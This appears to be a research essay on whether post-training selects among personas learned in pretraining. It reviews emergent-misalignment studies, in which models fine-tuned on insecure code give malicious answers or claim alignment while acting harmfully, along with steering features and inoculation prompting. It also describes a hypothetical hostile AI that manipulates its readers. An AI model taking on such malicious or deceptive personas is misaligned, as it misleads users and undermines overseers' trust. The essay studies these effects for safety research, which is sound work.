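Some of the evidence comes from training on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write deliberately insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips security flaws into a program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century.

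Assistants also behave in human-like ways that their developers had no obvious reason to reward. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Another Claude model, given the opening words of a thought about its secret goal, wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. These cases are weaker evidence, because a model that copied common phrases without linking any traits together might give the same responses.

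The third kind of evidence comes from inside the networks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could identify emotions from the activity of models without post-training as accurately as from models with it. Models therefore seem to develop much of their ability to represent characters before post-training. However, researchers may find reused features easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

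### How much personas explain

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas matter but unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour they explain. The possibilities range from an underlying network that has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant to a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals.

One of their experiments counts against pure simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin, where heads meant a task the model preferred and tails meant a harmful one. When the model had to continue the user's text, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The network without post-training typically gave each about 50% across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. The cause could be a goal of the network itself, or the Assistant's traits could have carried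 over to the other characters.

Selection could also produce behaviour that no single persona has. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads its users even though neither persona lies.

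A critic of the persona selection model objected that it could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If training on insecure code had left a language model harmless, supporters could have said it had become a careless programmer. Marks replied that the flaws in the training data rarely look like ordinary carelessness. By Marks's estimate, about a sixth of the examples gave every user full access to a file when nobody had asked for that. Marks added that the trained model should be compared with the same model before the training, so it doesn't matter that malicious programmers are rare.

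The reply is right about the direction of the change. If malicious people write such code more often than others, seeing it makes malice more probable, however rare malice was to begin with. But the account doesn't predict the size of the change, and it leaves researchers free to choose afterwards which personas to consider. The critic's request for advance predictions is therefore reasonable.

Experiments published in 2026 disagree about the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any harmful training. Blocking them during that training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without that training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This supports the view that harmful training selects an existing persona, although the model had already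 been through ordinary post-training, so the directions may have formed then rather than in pretraining.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model separately on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned. This counts against the idea of one persona with linked traits, though a deceitful persona would also claim to be aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training both changes the weight on each persona and damages the model's ability to simulate different ones.

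Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that strengthening single features could make aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Further training on related documents written by people did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. One explanation is that a nasty document is evidence only about its author, while a nasty answer in a dialogue is evidence about the Assistant.

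### Matching demonstrators to personas

The parallel with agents trained on recorded behaviour runs as follows.

| Agent trained on recordings | Language model |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Persona |
| Recorded play | Pretraining text |
| Behaviour cloning | Pretraining |
| History of the episode | Text or conversation so far |
| Requested return, goal or quality | Prompt, or post-training |

The parallel in the first row is the loosest. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents, which is close to a demonstrator. But it describes the Assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers, so the Assistant may not resemble any single writer. In the terms used for game-playing agents, assembling it is partly selection and partly stitching.

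The last row combines two different procedures, prompting and post-training. A prompt changes only the model's input, not the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its effect ends when the prompt is removed. Post-training changes the parameters and so affects every later conversation. A request for a high return works like a prompt, although the network must first learn how returns relate to actions.

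Marks and colleagues describe a strict view on which post-training is still a form of conditioning. Each training example, with input xᵢ and answer yᵢ, counts as evidence about the persona k:

new p(k) ∝ old p(k) · p(y₁ | x₁, k) · p(y₂ | x₂, k) · …

Suppose a model gives malicious personas a weight of 1%. These personas put a flaw in half of their code examples, and the other personas put one in 5% of theirs. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of a malicious persona by ten, so the weight rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. Real training changes the model in small steps, so these numbers show only the direction of the shift.

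Real training can also change what each persona would do in a given situation, p(a | h, k), for example by teaching a harmless persona to write insecure code. The strict view holds that p(a | h, k) never changes. Marks and colleagues consider this view somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models contain some new features, which made up under 1% of the total in one study.

Reinforcement learning can also come close to conditioning. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss a proof about training that rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained behaviour. If π₀ is the pretrained model, r(y) the reward for answer y and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

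π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Multi-Game Decision Transformer uses a formula of the same form to choose its target returns. In practice the match is imperfect, because models trained this way often produce only a few kinds of answer and omit others that would earn as much reward. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that the reward may not determine which condition the training imposes. A model rewarded for helpfulness might predict a helpful AI or an AI that pretends to be helpful.

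One chess project used both procedures. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) pretrained a network on 1.07 billion online games. In one branch, Badanin trained it to follow written descriptions of a style, including "You are Magnus Carlsen in his prime". When told to castle on the queen's side, the network did so in 94% of games against the engine Stockfish, up from 13%. In the other branch, Badanin trained 14 separate copies, each on the games of one top player. This method changes the parameters and needs no prompt.

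Further training can also change how strongly a prompt affects the model's behavior. Badanin trained the first branch to prefer a game's moves when they were paired with a correct description over the same moves paired with a wrong one. After this training, the model traded queens early in 67% of games when asked to, up from 53%. Its playing strength without a prompt hardly changed.

Training on one player's games doesn't always move a model towards that player. Maia4All needed only 20 games to adapt to a player, but it had first learned to represent many individual players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports that Maia-2, which skipped that step, barely improved with 20 games, and that the original Maia got worse even with 1,000. A small amount of data may select a demonstrator only if the network already distinguishes that demonstrator from others.

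### Pretraining on good and bad text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) is the closest link between return conditioning and language models. They used an automatic scorer to choose a marker meaning "good" or "bad", which they placed before each sentence or line of code in the pretraining data. They trained the model to predict the text with its markers, and at run time they started it with the "good" marker. Korbak and colleagues compare the method with Decision Transformer.

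The experiments used models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens, with separate models for avoiding offensive text, personal information and badly formatted code. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. The model's general language ability stayed about the same, but it was worse at writing working code.

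Removing bad documents also reduced bad output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Giving good text more weight in training, as advantage-weighted regression does, helped only slightly and also reduced general ability. Models trained on labelled text could learn from bad text without imitating it. Atari and robot experiments show the same advantage of labels over filtering or weighting, so this part of the parallel holds well.

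The timing of the labels also mattered. In the test on personal information, the model that had labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, where lower is better. Models that had them only for about the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that would make the models reveal personal information. After ten rounds of this search, the model with labels throughout scored as badly as a model with late labels did after one.

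None of this shows that the "good" marker selects a kind of author. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences or lines worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. If the marker worked mainly by selecting a polite author, labelling whole documents should have worked nearly as well, since most documents have one main author. The marker seems more likely to reweight single sentences, as with the robot model π∗0.6, whose labels apply to single actions. A better test of whether the marker selects a persona would be to label text only for offensive language and check whether the model also became more honest or careful.

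Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 later got good results on offensive text when only a fraction of its pretraining data had markers. More recent work tries to change the available personas. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it worse. This is closer to adding demonstrators than to choosing among those already in the data.

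### Explaining bad behaviour in the training prompt

Developers can also keep the effects of narrow training from spreading by changing the training prompts. In inoculation prompting, the training examples still contain insecure code, but the user now asks for it. The resulting model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

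The formula for the weight on each persona gives the same answer. Malicious personas supply an unrequested flaw far more often than helpful ones, so each example of one shifts the weight towards the malicious personas. If the user asks for the flaw, nearly every persona supplies it, so the probabilities p(y | x, k) are almost equal and the example barely changes the weights.

π0.7's mistake labels may work in a similar way. This comparison is an inference, since neither the robot researchers nor Marks and colleagues make it. In both cases the model trains on bad behaviour with an input that accounts for it, and at run time the user leaves that input out or asks for the opposite.

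However, a mistake label keeps the robot from repeating the same mistake, whereas inoculation prompting keeps one bad behaviour from leading to others. To test the parallel, robot researchers could train a model on one operator's careless folding, with and without mistake labels, and see whether the model also becomes careless at pouring.

The choice of training prompt matters in language models too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models on four kinds of behaviour under different system messages, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The further a message moved the model's internal persona from its default, the less the trained behaviour spread to other settings. This suggests that an inoculation prompt might work by evoking a different character as well as by making the behaviour innocent.

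### A test in agents with known demonstrators

Agents with known demonstrators allow a more decisive test. Researchers could train a model on all the demonstrators, then train it further on one demonstrator's choices in one part of the task. If the further training selects that demonstrator, the model should also behave more like that demonstrator in the rest of the task.

No experiment of this kind seems to have appeared for game, chess or robot models. Badanin trained on whole games by each player, so any change in the endgame could come directly from the endgames in the data. The nearest result outside pure text comes from Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). They took a model that answers questions about images and trained it on about 1,500 racially stereotyped comments on photographs of faces. Another model rated its answers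 for harm from 0 to 100, keeping the worst of three. The score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on ordinary photographs and reached 41.2 on questions without images. The fine-tuned model produces words rather than actions, and nobody knows which personas it had learned.

The larger effect on images also fits a rival explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behaviour spreads most to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. They conclude that this spread is fundamentally different from a change of persona. A good test therefore has to distinguish the effect of links between a demonstrator's habits from the effect of similarity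 between situations.

Chess suits this purpose because one player makes choices in both the opening and the endgame. Researchers could build several chess programs of equal strength, each with its own habits in both phases. They would pretrain a network on complete games between the programs, with the programs' names removed, and then fine-tune it on the openings of one program, X. The network should take the whole game as input, because otherwise it cannot learn that certain openings and endgame habits belong to the same player.

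Suppose there are only two chess programs. X opens with the queen's pawn in 80% of games and brings its king forward early in 90% of endgames. For Y, the figures are 20% and 30%. If the model is then trained further on X's openings alone, the two explanations predict different endgame play.

| Network | Queen's pawn opening | Early king move |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 50% | 60% |
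| After, if training selects X | 80% | 90% |
| After, if the change stays local | 80% | 60% |

A simple measure is the share of the possible shift that occurs:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (X's rate − rate before)

The value is 1 if the network fully adopts X's endgame and 0 if its endgame doesn't change. Selection also predicts the effect of weaker training. If the training openings come from a mixture that plays the queen's pawn in 65% of games, they fit a weight of 75% on X, so the endgame rate should rise to 75%.

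The most important control is a second network pretrained on games in which a randomly chosen program takes over after move 20, so the opening doesn't predict which program plays the endgame. Both networks get the same further training and test positions. If endgame play shifts in the first network but not in the second, the shift depends on which habits occurred together in the pretraining games. If it shifts equally in both, similarity between positions is a better explanation.

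Several other comparisons would help:

- Further training on openings from all the programs would show how much any extra training changes the endgame.
- Giving the network X's openings as input, with no further training, would show whether a prompt produces the same shift.
- Naming X in the further training would test the equivalent of inoculation prompting. Play without the name should then change less.

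Researchers should take the test positions from standard openings that don't identify any program, and compare the same positions before and after training. They should also match superficial features such as game length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that the apparently rapid reversal of emergent misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

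*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trains language models on a persona, such as an unsafe character, in one subject area and measures how often the persona appears there and in other areas. The two rates are often related regularly enough to predict one from the other. The same measurements in chess could show whether a habit spreads gradually during training or appears all at once.

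A positive result would show that narrow training can select a demonstrator in a sequence model, but not that emergent misalignment works this way, because personas overlap far more than a few artificial programs do. A follow-up test could use human players with equal ratings, or robot operators whose habits are recorded in several tasks.

### Asking for more than anyone has done

If training selects among personas, developers have to consider what each example implies about whoever would produce it. A small set of examples could bring in many unwanted habits, or many good ones. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign an emergently misaligned model.

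Selection also makes some requests dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who asks a language model that predicts text accurately for something better than people are likely to write. In their chess example, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 would most likely have come from outstanding humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. Similarly, a model asked for a complete solution to a very hard research problem may predict what an advanced AI would write.

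This becomes dangerous if the predicted AI is hostile, because it might write something that looks like a solution but manipulates the reader. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability that such an AI already exists and would certainly produce the requested text. The weight it gives that AI then depends on how likely people are to produce the text themselves.

| Chance that people produce it | Weight on the hostile AI |
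|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The demonstrator weight applies here too, but to a demonstrator who need not appear in the data. An extreme request favoured lucky gambles in the gambling task, whereas here it favours a different kind of author. The argument depends on the model being able to simulate that author, and there is little evidence for this from return-conditioned agents. When asked for higher returns than their data contain, they have sometimes played worse, and none has been shown to imitate a stronger demonstrator absent from its data.

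Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers start with modest requests, make them gradually more demanding, and stop as soon as the results no longer improve, since going further adds risk without adding ability. Conditioning on a reward, as Decision Transformer does, lets developers choose the level exactly, but it also lets a careless user easily ask for far too much. π0.7's requested pace is cautious by this standard, because some demonstrators had already reached it.

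If post-training does not work by selection, this danger shrinks, and so does the risk that a few bad examples will change a model's whole character. But good behaviour in one setting would be poor evidence about behaviour in another. A model that is honest in conversation might have learned to behave quite differently when operating a computer, so developers would have to test each kind of work separately. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, which researchers can look for inside the network. Goals that post-training created from scratch might not resemble any human trait, so a search for familiar traits could miss them.
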